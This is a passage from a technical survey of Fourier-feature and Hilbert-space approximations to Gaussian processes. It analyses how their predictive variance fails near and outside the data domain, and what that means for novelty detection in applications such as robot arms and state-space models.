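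In the first experiments, the approximation used the true lengthscale and prior variance. With a wide domain but too few functions, the estimated function was too smooth because the high-frequency waves were missing. With plenty of functions but a narrow domain, the mean was wrong mainly near the edges, while the standard deviation was wrong throughout. The standard deviation generally had a larger error than the mean, so a model whose predictions look right may still be unsuitable for novelty detection.

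The effect was milder in Solin and Särkkä's simulation, which used 32 functions and a domain extended by 10% in each direction. The 95% confidence region differed from the exact one only near the boundaries. The noise variance might explain the difference between the two studies. Riutort-Mayol and colleagues do not list it among the parameters they fixed, so they may have estimated it from the data. A model forced to zero at the edges fits the outermost data badly, and if this raises the noise estimate, the error bars widen everywhere.

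In the next experiment, Riutort-Mayol and colleagues also estimated the lengthscale and the prior variance, by sampling from their posterior distribution, and compared the results with those of the exact GP. About 15 functions with c between 1.5 and 2.5 gave the best combination of accuracy and computing time. Ten functions with c = 1.5 might be enough for some uses. A wider domain needed more functions, because the same number of sines then covers a longer interval. Below a certain c, the results were inaccurate no matter how many functions were used.

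To turn such findings into rules, they simulated many combinations of lengthscale, c and m. They counted an approximation as accurate if

∫ |k(τ) − k̃(τ)| dτ < 0.01 · ∫ k(τ) dτ

Here k̃ is the approximate kernel and τ the separation between two inputs. The total error must therefore stay below 1% of the area under the exact kernel. The resulting rules cover the squared exponential kernel and two kernels from the Matérn family, which describe rougher functions:

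| Kernel | Functions needed, m | Smallest valid c | m for l = 0.3, S = 1, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 1.75·c·S/l | 3.2·l/S | 9 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 2.65·c·S/l | 4.1·l/S | 14 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 3.42·c·S/l | 4.5·l/S | 18 |

In all three cases, c must also be at least 1.2. For the squared exponential kernel with l = 0.3 and S = 1, the rule requires 9 functions at c = 1.5 and 15 at c = 2.5, which agrees with the experiment.

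With m = 1.75·c·S/l, the highest frequency kept is 2.75/l, or 2.75 standard deviations of the kernel's Gaussian spectrum. About 0.6% of the prior variance lies above it. The same calculation with the constants for the Matérn 5/2 and Matérn 3/2 kernels gives 0.9% and 1.3%. Rougher functions have more of their variance at high frequencies, so they need more sines to capture about the same share of it.

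The lower limit on c is less reassuring. Since L = c·S, the condition c ≥ 3.2·l/S only requires the edge of the domain to be at least 3.2 lengthscales from the middle. The 1% criterion compares the kernels only for pairs of inputs in which one input is at the middle, so it does not measure the variance at inputs near the edge of the data. For the example with l = 0.3, the rules allow c = 1.2 with seven functions, although the last data point is then only two-thirds of a lengthscale from the edge of the domain.

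### Checking the fitted lengthscale

The rules depend on the lengthscale, which users don't know before they fit the model. Riutort-Mayol and colleagues therefore use the rule in reverse, to calculate from m and c the shortest lengthscale the model can represent, 1.75·c·S/m. If the fitted lengthscale is shorter than that, the model lacks some of the fast waves needed to fit the data.

Their procedure begins with a guess for the lengthscale, between 0.5 and 1 times the half-range. The user calculates the smallest valid c and m for that guess, fits the model and compares the fitted lengthscale with the guess, allowing a tolerance of 0.01. (They subtract the tolerance from the fitted value in their instructions but add it in their tables.) If the fitted lengthscale is too short, the user repeats these steps with it as the new guess. Once the check passes, the user adds five basis functions and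 refits until the lengthscale and the predictive accuracy stop changing.

For one dataset, the exact GP had a lengthscale of 0.25. An initial guess of 0.5 led to c = 1.6 and six basis functions, and the fitted lengthscale was 0.24, so the check failed. With c = 1.2 and nine basis functions, the fitted lengthscale was 0.26 and the check succeeded. The typical difference between the approximation's predictions and the exact GP's fell from 0.21 in the first fit to 0.02 in the second, and adding five more basis functions reduced it to 0.01.

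When the lengthscale is uncertain over a wide range, c must be large enough for the longest plausible value and m large enough for the shortest. Engels and Andorra (2024), in *Gaussian Processes*, a guide to the method in the modelling library PyMC, use the example of data from −5 to 95 with lengthscales between 1 and 50. For the Matérn 5/2 kernel, the rules then give c = 4.1 and 543 functions. With the squared exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 50, some weights have prior variances so small that the computer rounds them to zero, so Engels and Andorra suggest using a Matérn kernel or leaving out the corresponding functions.

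They also recommend comparing the approximate covariance matrix with the exact one. In a two-dimensional example with a lengthscale of 3, c = 1.2 was generally too small, regardless of the number of functions. With c = 5 and 15 functions per dimension, the two matrices looked alike. But with only two functions per dimension, c = 5 gave a worse match than c = 1.2, because so few sines over a wide domain cannot capture short-range variation.

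A successful lengthscale check indicates that the model can represent the function where there are data, but it doesn't test the variance beyond the data. The procedure also tends to end with a small c. In its worked examples with lengthscales up to 0.25, the final c was 1.2, which gives the narrowest domain the rules allow.

### The variance near the edge

All the sines are zero at x = L and x = −L, so the model is certain that the function is zero there. Engels and Andorra say that the functions "pinch" to zero. A short derivation from the formulas above gives the range of this effect. The product of two sines is half the difference of two cosines:

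sin a · sin b = ½ [cos(a − b) − cos(a + b)]

If we apply this to every term of the approximate kernel, the sum splits into two. The first sum depends on x − x′ and is a close approximation to the exact kernel. The second depends on x + x′. Solin and Särkkä make the same split in their proof, where they show only that the second sum shrinks as L grows. For the squared exponential kernel we can be more precise. Near the right-hand edge, with enough functions,

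k̃(x, x′) ≈ k(x − x′) − k(2L − x − x′)

The point 2L − x′ is the mirror image of x′ on the other side of the edge. The approximation therefore subtracts the covariance that x would have with the reflection of x′. Setting x′ = x gives the prior variance:

k̃(x, x) ≈ 1 − exp(−2(L − x)²/l²)

A novelty test depends on this prior variance because the predictive variance cannot exceed it. The table shows the prior variance for L = 1.5 and l = 0.3. The last two columns show the predictive variance of the exact GP and of the approximation after one observation at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01. All values are calculated from the formulas.

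| Input x | Prior variance, HSGP | Predictive variance, exact GP | Predictive variance, HSGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |

The exact variance keeps rising as the input moves away from the observation. The approximate variance peaks at 0.31, near x = 1.25, and then falls to zero at the edge of the domain, where it is lower than at the observation. An input at 1.4 gets about the same score as one at 1.1, although it is four times as far from the observation. This error changes how the inputs rank, so rescaling the variance cannot correct it.

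The effect fades quickly with distance from the edge. The prior variance is 0.989 at 1.5 lengthscales from the edge and 0.9997 at 2. With c = 1.5, as in the table, the whole data range is nearly unaffected. With c = 1.2, which the rules also allow, the prior variance at the last data point is only 0.59.

Solin and Särkkä regard the edge effects as a minor problem because, outside the training inputs, a GP with a stationary kernel only returns to its prior mean and variance, so little is lost if the approximation fails there. This is reasonable for prediction, but a novelty test depends on that return to the prior variance.

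### Inputs outside the domain

The sine formula still gives a number when x lies outside the domain. Consider an input at a distance d beyond the right-hand edge and another at the same distance inside it. Since ωⱼ · 2L = πj,

φⱼ(L + d) = (1/√L) · sin(πj + ωⱼd) = (−1)ʲ · (1/√L) · sin(ωⱼd)

φⱼ(L − d) = (1/√L) · sin(πj − ωⱼd) = −(−1)ʲ · (1/√L) · sin(ωⱼd)

So every sine function at L + d is minus its value at L − d. The predictive variance is quadratic in φ(x), so the minus signs cancel and v(L + d) = v(L − d) exactly, for any data, noise level and number of functions. With L = 1.5, x = 3 gets the same variance as x = 0, the middle of the data. The predicted mean at x = 3 is minus the mean at 0, so the model predicts the wrong sign with low variance.

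The pattern continues indefinitely because the left-hand edge acts as a mirror too. All the frequencies are multiples of π/(2L), so the functions all repeat after a distance of only 4L, which is 6 in the example. Random Fourier features have unrelated frequencies, so they don't share a short period like this.

To estimate the effect on the AUROC, suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly over the data range, and novel inputs evenly over a very long stretch outside the domain. The reflections place a fraction 1/c of the novel inputs inside the data range, where the test can do no better than chance. If the test ranked all the others correctly, the AUROC would be at most 1 − 1/(2c), which is 0.67 for c = 1.5 and 0.88 for c = 4. In practice it would be lower, because some of the remaining inputs land near an edge of the domain, where the variance is close to zero.

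Riutort-Mayol and colleagues define the sine functions to be zero outside the domain. A program that implemented this definition would avoid the reflections, but it would give every input outside the domain a variance of zero, so the test would rank all of those inputs as more familiar than the training data.

PyMC's source code uses the sine formula without this restriction. When a user asks for predictions at new inputs, the program puts them into the formula with the L it calculated from the training data, without checking whether they lie inside the domain. It does warn the user when c is below 1.2. According to the documentation, both training and prediction data should lie well within the boundary. The documentation's example has training inputs between 0 and 1 and c = 4, so the domain runs from −1.5 to 2.5. In that model, an input at 4.5 would get the same uncertainty as one at 0.5.

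### Wider domains and range checks

The simplest remedy is to choose the domain based on the inputs the model may receive, not only the training data. Engels and Andorra advise users setting c to consider where they will need predictions. For the squared exponential kernel, the calculation above suggests a margin of at least one and a half lengthscales beyond the farthest input that needs a score, because the prior variance there is then within about 1% of its correct value.

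To use the variance as a graded measure of novelty, the domain must also be large enough for the variance to rise. It rises over about two lengthscales from a single observation, so the domain should extend about three and a half lengthscales beyond the data. For l = 0.3 and S = 1, this gives L = 2.05 and requires 12 functions. The variance rises more slowly when there are many observations near the end of the data, because they also determine the function's slope, so the margin should then be larger.

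In one dimension, a wide domain is practical because the number of functions grows only in proportion to L. Covering all inputs up to 10, ten times the half-range of the data, takes about 61 functions, and covering those up to 100 takes about 590. But inputs can still fall outside any finite domain, since a faulty sensor can deliver an input of any size and a moving robot's state can leave the domain during operation.

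An explicit range check handles these cases. Before calculating the variance, the program checks whether the input lies outside the domain or within one and a half lengthscales of an edge. If so, it assigns the input the prior variance and flags it as novel. As long as this zone begins at least two lengthscales from the data, the exact GP would usually give nearly the same variance, and the check takes little extra computation. With c = 1.5 in the example, the zone would start at x = 1.05, right beside the data, and the test would do little more than check the data's range. The range check therefore works best with a wider domain.

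Inside the domain and away from its edges, the variance can reveal gaps in the data that a range check would miss. In a two-dimensional example with 900 basis functions, Engels and Andorra withheld a strip of data, and the model's standard deviation rose there.

The problem doesn't arise on surfaces without an edge, such as a sphere, because no boundary forces the functions to vanish. Solin and Särkkä modelled temperatures at 11,028 locations around the globe, using 1,089 functions that are the counterpart of sines on a sphere. Most of the observations came from the continents, and the contours of the model's standard deviation matched the continents well.

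### More than one input

With several input variables, the basis functions are products of one sine per variable, and the model needs every combination. If it uses m₁ sines for the first variable, m₂ for the second and so on, the total is m₁·m₂·…·m_D. The rules for one dimension then give the following totals for S = 1, with 22 sines per variable in the last column, the figure that Riutort-Mayol and colleagues use for a lengthscale of 0.1:

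| Input variables | l = 0.3, c = 1.2 | l = 0.3, c = 2 | l = 0.1, c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 49 | 144 | 484 |
| 3 | 343 | 1,728 | 10,648 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 20,736 | 234,256 |

The method works well in two dimensions. Solin and Särkkä used 1,728 functions to map the annual precipitation at 5,776 weather stations in the United States. The map was practically identical to that of the exact GP, and it took less than 30 seconds to compute on a laptop, compared with about 18 minutes for the exact GP.

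With three input variables, the advantage depends on the data. Riutort-Mayol and colleagues fitted a simulated function with lengthscales of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 to 1,000 observations and needed 21 × 10 × 12 = 2,520 basis functions, more than the number of observations. In a study of leukaemia survival with 1,043 patients, using 15 basis functions for each of three variables made the approximation slower than the exact GP. They found that even moderately varying functions become demanding to approximate beyond three variables, and that the method starts to become impractical beyond five. Waxman and Djurić likewise put the limit at about three.

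The extra margin that a novelty test needs increases the number of basis functions, especially in higher dimensions. Widening the domain from c = 1.2 to c = 2 takes 1.7 times as many functions in one dimension, but about five times as many in three. A narrow domain also lowers the prior variance more in three dimensions, because for the squared exponential kernel this variance is the product of the one-dimensional values. With l = 0.3 and c = 1.2, it is 0.59 at the end of the data range in one dimension and 0.59³ = 0.2 at a corner of it in three. An input at such a corner would therefore score at most 0.2 even with no training data nearby, compared with 1 under the exact GP.

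Waxman and Djurić suggest additive models for problems with more variables, as do Riutort-Mayol and colleagues. These models sum functions of one or two variables each, so the number of sines adds up across the functions instead of multiplying. With one function per variable and 12 sines per function, ten variables require 120 sines in total.

A novelty test based on an additive model can miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, although it can detect an unfamiliar value of a single variable. Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and that there are accurate measurements at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then f(1, 1) must equal f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0), so the model's predictive variance at (1, 1) is very small, even if the lengthscale is so short that a GP without the additive assumption would treat this input as wholly novel.

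## Methods that restore the missing variance

Random Fourier features and the Hilbert-space approximation both replace the GP's prior with a finite sum of waves. All the model's variance lies in the weights of the waves, so almost none is left once the data have determined the weights. *Variational Fourier Features for Gaussian Processes* (Hensman, Durrande and Solin, 2016) keeps the original prior and approximates only the posterior, so whatever the waves cannot express stays in the model as uncertainty.

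### The two parts of the variance

Their method is a sparse variational GP, a model that summarises the function by m random variables, each computed linearly from f. The usual summaries are the function's values at m representative inputs, called inducing points. Hensman and colleagues use m Fourier coefficients instead. The data change the distribution of the summaries, and the rest of the function keeps the distribution it had under the prior, given the summaries. The predictive variance is then

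v(x) = [k(x, x) − a(x)ᵀA⁻¹a(x)] + a(x)ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻¹a(x)

Here a(x) lists the prior covariances between f(x) and the m summaries, A is the summaries' prior covariance matrix, and Σ is their posterior covariance matrix. The term in square brackets is the prior variance at x that the summaries do not explain. The other term comes from the uncertainty that remains in the summaries after seeing the data.

The bracketed term does not depend on the observations, so they cannot reduce it. If the summaries explain 97% of the prior variance at some input, at least 3% of it remains there however many observations there are. With random Fourier features, the weights of the waves are the summaries, and they explain all of the prior variance at every input. The bracketed term is then zero everywhere, which leaves only the formula that falls toward zero once the data cover every feature direction.

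Such a floor helps a novelty test only if it is higher for novel inputs than for familiar ones. With inducing points, the bracket is zero at each point and grows with distance from them, so placing the points among the data meets this condition. With Fourier coefficients, whether the floor meets it depends on how the coefficients are defined.

### Fourier coefficients on an interval

Hensman and colleagues define the Fourier coefficients of f on an interval that contains the data, because the Fourier transform over the whole line would give variables with infinite variance. They use only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in the interval, and they replace the ordinary integral with an inner product suited to the kernel. The covariance between f(x) and each coefficient is then exactly a sine or cosine inside the interval and fades to zero outside it, at a rate that depends on the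 kernel's lengthscale and smoothness.

This fading is what a novelty test needs. Far outside the interval a(x) is zero, both terms that contain it vanish, and the variance equals the prior variance. For the Matérn 1/2 kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/l), their formulas imply a simple rule at a distance d beyond the edge:

v(edge + d) = 1 − (1 − v(edge)) · exp(−2d/l)

The exact GP's variance follows the same rule, so the approximation adds no further error outside the interval. If the variance is 0.1 at the edge, it rises to 0.88 one lengthscale beyond the edge and 0.98 two lengthscales beyond.

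Near the edge, the approximation has a flaw of its own. Every wave has the same value at both ends of the interval, so no number of waves can express a function whose values there differ. Hensman and colleagues point out that this difference ends up in the unexplained part. For the Matérn 1/2 kernel, a wide interval and unlimited frequencies, one can calculate the unexplained variance exactly:

| Position | Unexplained prior variance |
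|---|---|
| 2 lengthscales inside the edge | 0.01 |
| 1 lengthscale inside | 0.07 |
| 0.5 lengthscales inside | 0.18 |
| At the edge | 0.50 |
| 0.5 lengthscales outside | 0.82 |
| 1 lengthscale outside | 0.93 |
| 2 lengthscales outside | 0.99 |

Variational Fourier features have too much variance near the edge of their domain, unlike the Hilbert-space approximation, which has too little. If the data come within a lengthscale of the edge, a test based on these features may flag some familiar inputs as novel, but it does not miss novel ones. A margin of two lengthscales between the data and the edge makes the error negligible for this kernel.

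Hensman and colleagues tested different intervals on data from a GP with a lengthscale of 0.2. An interval narrower than the data gave a poor fit regardless of the number of frequencies. With 8 or 16 frequencies, a very wide interval produced spurious waves, but with 32 it gave a sensible fit.

### Comparison with random features

In their main comparison, Hensman and colleagues fitted an exact GP with the Matérn 1/2 kernel to a small one-dimensional dataset and used its parameters in both approximations. With 20 frequencies, the random features fitted poorly and the variational features did visibly better. With 100, the variational model matched the exact GP to within numerical precision, whereas random features differed clearly from it even with 500. They acknowledge that the kernel favours the variational method. Its spectral density has heavy tails, so many of the randomly drawn frequencies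 are very high. The difference would be smaller for smoother kernels.

The match to numerical precision is in the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which variational methods maximise. The ELBO never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, and the gap between them is the KL divergence from the approximate distribution over functions to the exact one. This divergence is at least as large as the divergence for the function's value at any single input. The gap therefore limits the error in the variance at every input, including those far from the training data, whereas the guarantees for random features cover only a bounded region. If the gap is 0.01, the variance is within about 20% of the exact value everywhere. If it is 0.1, the variance may be anywhere from half to 1.8 times the exact value.

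The gap is unknown for a large dataset because the exact marginal likelihood takes too much computation. But if the kernel's parameters stay fixed, adding frequencies on the same interval never lowers the ELBO. A user can therefore add frequencies until the ELBO stops rising, then widen the interval and check again.

Hensman and colleagues also repeated Gal and Turner's experiment with gaps in the solar irradiance record, this time with a Matérn 5/2 kernel. With 50 frequencies, the variational features gave nearly the same confidence intervals as the exact GP, and the small discrepancies vanished at 100. Fifty inducing points were too few, and the fitted lengthscale was long. Fitting by the ELBO tends to lengthen the lengthscale because the KL divergence is smaller for smoother functions, whereas random features tend to make it too short. A lengthscale that is too long makes the variance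 rise too slowly with distance, so the test misses novel inputs close to the data.

The method works only with certain Matérn kernels, and the number of features grows quickly with the number of input variables. A product kernel in D dimensions needs about (2M)ᴰ features, where M is the number of frequencies per variable. On simulated data with one to four input variables, variational features and inducing points were about equally accurate for the same computing time. When there were as many features as inducing points, the features were less accurate in more than one dimension because they also have to cover the margins around the data. The interval was 1.6 times as wide as the data in each dimension, so in four dimensions the volume was 6.6 times as large.

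Additive models avoid this growth. Hensman and colleagues fitted one with eight inputs and 30 frequencies per input to US flight delays, training on two-thirds of 5.9 million records. This took less than five minutes on a laptop. A method with inducing points was slightly more accurate but took about five hours on a cluster. *On Basis Function Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) likewise builds the multidimensional version of its method from separate one-dimensional blocks.

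### Integrated features and a repeating variance

*Integrated Variational Fourier Features for Fast Spatial Modelling with Gaussian Processes* (Cheema and Rasmussen, 2023) extends the idea to most stationary kernels, including the squared exponential. The method takes the Fourier transform over the whole line but averages it over narrow frequency bands, which makes the variances finite. As in the Hilbert-space approximation and the method of Hensman and colleagues, the features do not depend on the lengthscale, so one pass through the data is enough.

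On simulated data, the method was often around 30 times as fast as inducing points at the same accuracy. On three real spatial datasets, the fast variational methods were typically more than twice as fast. For the squared exponential kernel, Cheema and Rasmussen proved that the number of features needs to grow only in proportion to √n. They expect the method to perform poorly with about four or more input dimensions.

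Cheema and Rasmussen used random splits of each dataset in their experiments, so they did not test the variance outside the range of the data, where the formulas predict a serious failure. The exact covariance between f(x) and a band average decays as x moves away from the origin. To simplify the calculation, they replace it with a wave of constant amplitude, and they note that the approximation gets worse as x grows. This replacement makes the unexplained variance the same at every input, so it raises all scores equally and does not change their ranking.

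The remaining term repeats about every 1.05 data widths. The frequencies are spaced 0.95/W apart, where W is the width of the data, and each is an odd multiple of half that spacing. Shifting x by W/0.95 therefore reverses the sign of every wave, and the signs cancel in the variance. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, an input at 1.55 gets the same variance as one at 0.50. When novel inputs are spread evenly over a long stretch outside the data, 95% of them get the same variance as a point within the training range, and the AUROC is at most about 0.53.

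A smaller spacing would move the repetition farther away but require more features. The range check recommended for the Hilbert-space approximation would also work. Inside the range, the method can still reveal gaps in the data.

### Chosen frequencies instead of random ones

Another group of methods keeps the simple weighted sum of waves but chooses the frequencies better. Bochner's theorem expresses the kernel as an integral over frequencies, and numerical integration, or quadrature, replaces such an integral with a weighted sum at selected points:

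k(x, x′) ≈ Σ aⱼ cos(ωⱼ(x − x′))

With random features, all the weights aⱼ are equal and the error shrinks only as 1/√m. In *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, Krause and Mutný chose the points and weights by a Gaussian quadrature rule for the squared exponential kernel. The error then falls exponentially with the number of features, and both the mean and the variance become accurate. *Gauss-Legendre Features for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) uses a different rule that also covers Matérn kernels. For n observations, the number of features it needs grows only as a power of log n, so there can be far fewer features than observations.

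These methods prevent the variance from collapsing by removing spurious correlations between distant inputs, as long as the sum is accurate at the distances involved. They leave no unexplained variance as a floor. Accuracy is hard to achieve at large distances, because cos(ω(x − x′)) then oscillates quickly as ω changes. Gaussian quadrature approximates the integrand with a polynomial, which fits many oscillations poorly.

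In *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, Li, Balakirsky and Mak (2024) demonstrated the missing variance by training models on 5,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and testing them on inputs between −1 and 1. All models used the exact GP's parameters. Away from the data, random features gave a variance that was much too small, as did Krause and Mutný's rule. The Gauss–Legendre rule did slightly better.

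Their own rule replaces the polynomials with sums of cosines. It cuts off the kernel's spectrum at a high frequency. With S frequencies, it integrates this truncated spectrum exactly at separations that are whole multiples of l/1.15, up to the multiple 2S − 1, where l is the lengthscale. For 70 frequencies, the largest such separation is about 120 lengthscales. Beyond it, the integral may not be exact, and spurious correlations can return because the model is still a finite sum of waves.

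In the solar irradiance experiment, the new rule with 70 frequencies gave predictions that looked the same as the exact GP's, including in the gaps. The intervals in the gaps were too narrow for the Gauss–Legendre rule with 70 frequencies and for random features with 300 frequencies. Hensman and colleagues found wide intervals there with 500 random features, although the predicted mean was wrong. The results may disagree because the kernels differed. Li and colleagues used the squared exponential, whereas Hensman and colleagues used the Matérn 5/2, which spreads the random frequencies more widely and may leave more directions undetermined by the data.

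On several benchmarks, random features had lower prediction error than quadrature until the number of features was moderately large. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because quadrature usually approximates the kernel more accurately but is badly wrong at a few distances between inputs. In a novelty test, such an error could give inputs at one of these distances from the data a spurious correlation with it, and so a low variance.

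The number of features required also limits how many inputs a method can handle. Li and colleagues' method needs (2K)ᴰ/2 frequencies for D inputs to match the accuracy of K frequencies for one input. For K = 10, this means 200 frequencies for two inputs, 4,000 for three and 80,000 for four. Krause and Mutný handle more inputs by assuming that the function is additive.

*Bayesian Fourier Features for Reduced Rank Gaussian Processes* (Galvis-Florez, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian quadrature, which treats the unknown integral as a random quantity and estimates both its value and its uncertainty. Many earlier low-rank methods are special cases of this approach. The new features outperformed other popular low-rank approximations over a wide range of lengthscales, which matters for novelty detection because the earlier rules differ most at short lengthscales. The uncertainty about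 the kernel could also indicate when a low variance is unreliable, but this use would need its own test on novel inputs.

### Random features for the prior only

Random features approximate the prior well and fail mainly when one conditions them on many observations. The usual way of drawing functions from an approximate GP, described in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), does exactly that: it draws the weights from their distribution given the data. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues proposed pathwise sampling, which uses the random features only for the prior and makes the correction for the data with the exact kernel:

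f_post(x) = f_prior(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − f_prior(X) − e)

The method draws a random function f_prior from the features, evaluates it at the training inputs X, and adds random noise e of variance s². It subtracts the result from the real observations y and uses the exact GP formula to extend this difference to other inputs. Repeating this gives a set of functions whose spread at x estimates the predictive variance.

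Far from the data, k(x) is zero, so the correction vanishes and only the prior draw remains. With sine–cosine pairs, the variance of that draw is exactly 1, even with a single frequency, where conditioning the weights made the variance collapse at every distance.

This approach again requires solving an n × n system, once per draw, during training. Each new input then needs n kernel values and, for each draw, one multiplication per training point. With 50,000 training points and 64 draws, this comes to about 3 million multiplications, compared with 2.5 billion for the exact variance formula and about a million for 1,024 random features. The solutions take up 26 MB, and the device must also store the training inputs.

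With 64 draws, the estimated variance has a typical random error of about 18%. This error doesn't matter when novel inputs have hundreds of times the variance of familiar ones, but it can change the order of inputs with similar variances. A thousand draws reduce it to about 4.5%. Cheema and Rasmussen mention a version that needs less computation, in which a small set of summaries replaces the full dataset in the correction. If the summaries are inducing points, the correction still fades far from the data, and there is no longer a large system of equations to solve.

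### How far near-exact GPs scale

The need for a feature approximation depends on how quickly a computer can solve the exact equations. Iterative methods improve a rough solution step by step, using only matrix-vector products. Each step takes about n² operations, and a moderate number of steps is usually enough, so the total grows roughly as n² instead of n³. The work also suits graphics processors. Lin needed a grid-like structure, which makes the products much faster, to reach five million examples.

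Having tens or hundreds of thousands of training observations is therefore no longer a strong reason to accept a collapsed variance. Computing the variance for each new input is still a problem. With a million observations, a single solver step for one exact variance takes about 10¹² operations. Pathwise sampling with 64 draws needs about 64 million multiplications per input and half a gigabyte to store the solutions, which is feasible on a server but not on a small device.

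Stopping the solver early does not make the variance collapse far from the data. The prediction multiplies any error in the solution by k(x), which is zero there, so a pathwise sample still returns to the prior. Closer to the data, the errors do affect the variance.

Some shortcuts that speed up the products make the variances less reliable. In Cheema and Rasmussen's experiments, a popular method that interpolates the kernel from a regular grid was very fast and predicted the mean well, but its variances were generally too small and sometimes negative.

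The table compares the methods for n observations, m features and S pathwise draws. The training column gives the work for the initial pass through the data for feature methods, and the work per solver step for the others.

| Method | Training | One new variance | Far from the data | Usable input dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | n·m², again for each lengthscale | m² | Can collapse at every distance | Many, if the data use up few directions |
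| Variational Fourier features | n·m² once | m² | Returns to the prior variance | About 3 or 4; more if additive |
| Integrated features | n·m² once | m² | Repeats after about 1.05 data widths | Up to about 3 |
| Quadrature features | n·m², again for each lengthscale | m² | Accurate up to a limited distance | 1 or 2, perhaps 3; more if additive |
| Pathwise sampling | S·n² per solver step | S·n | Returns to the prior variance | As for the exact GP |
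| Iterative near-exact GP | n² per solver step | n² per solver step | Returns to the prior variance | As for the exact GP |

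## Robots, state-space models and streaming data

Fourier-feature approximations work best for models with one or two inputs, such as the position of a robot arm as a function of time. In these systems, a robot arm can adjust its stiffness according to the predictive variance, and a learning agent can move toward places where the variance is high. Most studies of these systems test how well the approximation predicts, but not whether its variance can identify novel inputs.

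### A robot arm that learns from demonstrations

In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Processes and Random Features*, Caldarelli, Chatalic and colleagues (2023) studied a robot arm that learns movements from a person who guides it by hand. Each coordinate of the movement has its own GP, with time as the only input. The mean gives the path to follow, and the variance helps determine how stiffly the arm should hold it. The demonstrations agree closely in some parts of a movement and differ in others, so the noise variance changes over time. The only change to the GP formulas is that s²I becomes a diagonal matrix with a separate noise variance for each observation.

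The method also has to estimate the noise variances. It first fits a GP with constant noise to the demonstrations, then fits a second GP to the squared errors of the first. The second GP gives a noise variance for each moment. The method then refits the movement with these variances and repeats the cycle.

For known kernel parameters and noise variances, Caldarelli and colleagues proved that the errors in the mean and the variance, at a fixed list of times, shrink at least as fast as 1/√m with high probability. Their bound on the variance error grows with the number of observations roughly as n^1.5, whereas the earlier bound by Krause and Mutný grows as n³. But the theorem also requires a minimum number of features. For features with random phases, a prior variance of 1 and a smallest noise variance of s², the minimum is about

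(16n/s²) · log(16n/(s²δ))

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,286 observations, s² = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3 million features. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the error falls, but not that a practical number of features is enough.

The experiments covered three tasks: moving freely above a metal piece, inserting a tool into a track inside the piece, and pulling the wrinkles out of a bed sheet. Each task had five to seven demonstrations, totalling 864 to 1,286 observations. The errors in the mean and variance, relative to the exact GP, fell at the predicted rate. They were largest for the insertion task, probably because its variability changes sharply. The approximation also approached the exact GP when the kernel parameters and noise variances had to be estimated.

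This comparison gives little information about v(x), the part of the variance that a novelty test uses. Caldarelli and colleagues compared the total variance, v(x) plus the noise, and in the tests with known parameters both models received the same noise variances. Suppose the noise variance s² is 0.1 and n = 1,286 observations use up u = 20 feature directions. The average of v(x) over the training inputs is then s²u/n, or about 0.0016. An approximation that left out v(x) entirely would change the average total variance by only 1.5%.

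They did not test novelty detection, and they argue that variance starvation is harmless here because the arm only has to interpolate between densely spaced observations within a fixed task duration. That is reasonable for this use. Time is the only input, so the only novel inputs would be gaps in the demonstrations. If someone pushes the arm off course at a time the demonstrations cover, the variance does not change, because the arm's actual position is not an input.

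### Estimated states as inputs

Many systems have a state that nobody can observe directly. For example, ecologists know the historical numbers of lynx and hares in Canada only through records of how many pelts a trading company bought. Failenschmid, Vogelsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a state-space model for such systems:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + noise

yₜ = Λxₜ + noise

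Here xₜ is the hidden state at time t, yₜ contains the measurements and Λ is a matrix of coefficients. The function f determines how the state changes. It has a GP prior, which the Hilbert-space method approximates. The inputs to this GP are the states, which the program has to estimate together with f. Their range is therefore unknown beforehand, but the rules for choosing the domain and the number of sine functions depend on it.

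Failenschmid and colleagues solve this by extending the procedure of Riutort-Mayol and colleagues, which refits the model until its settings suit the estimated lengthscale. For each state, they fix the coefficient of one measured variable at 1, so that the two have the same scale. They use the variable's largest absolute value as the half-range for the first fit. Before each further fit, they reset the domain by changing the half-range to the largest absolute value of the estimated state.

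They used this procedure on the pelt records from 1845 to 1935 and on brain scans of a person whose palm was repeatedly stimulated. The sampler converged in every round, and both final models reproduced the main patterns in the data. The model of the two animal populations used 11 functions per state, for a total of 11 × 11 = 121, and the brain model used 14 × 12 = 168.

The estimated lengthscale strongly affects the margin around the data. The rules place the edge of the domain at least 3.2 lengthscales from the middle. For the animal populations, the lengthscale was 2.94 standard deviations of the data, so the edge is at least 9.4 standard deviations from the middle, far outside the data. For the brain scans, the lengthscale was 1.10, which allows an edge at 3.5. With that edge, a state value of 3 would have only about 36% of the correct prior variance.

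A narrow domain can do more harm here than in ordinary regression, because each prediction becomes the next input. If the system drifted to the edge of the domain, where the model fixes f at zero, the model would predict a jump back to the average state, with no uncertainty beyond the ordinary noise. Refitting may not reveal the problem, because the estimated states depend partly on f. A domain that is too narrow could pull those estimates inwards, and it would then appear wide enough.

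Failenschmid and colleagues checked the model's uncertainty with simulation-based calibration. For each of 200 parameter sets drawn from the prior, they simulated 200 time points from an exact GP model, fitted the approximation and recorded where each true value ranked among the posterior samples. If the uncertainty is correct, each true value is equally likely to take any rank. The ranks were consistent with this for models with one and two states.

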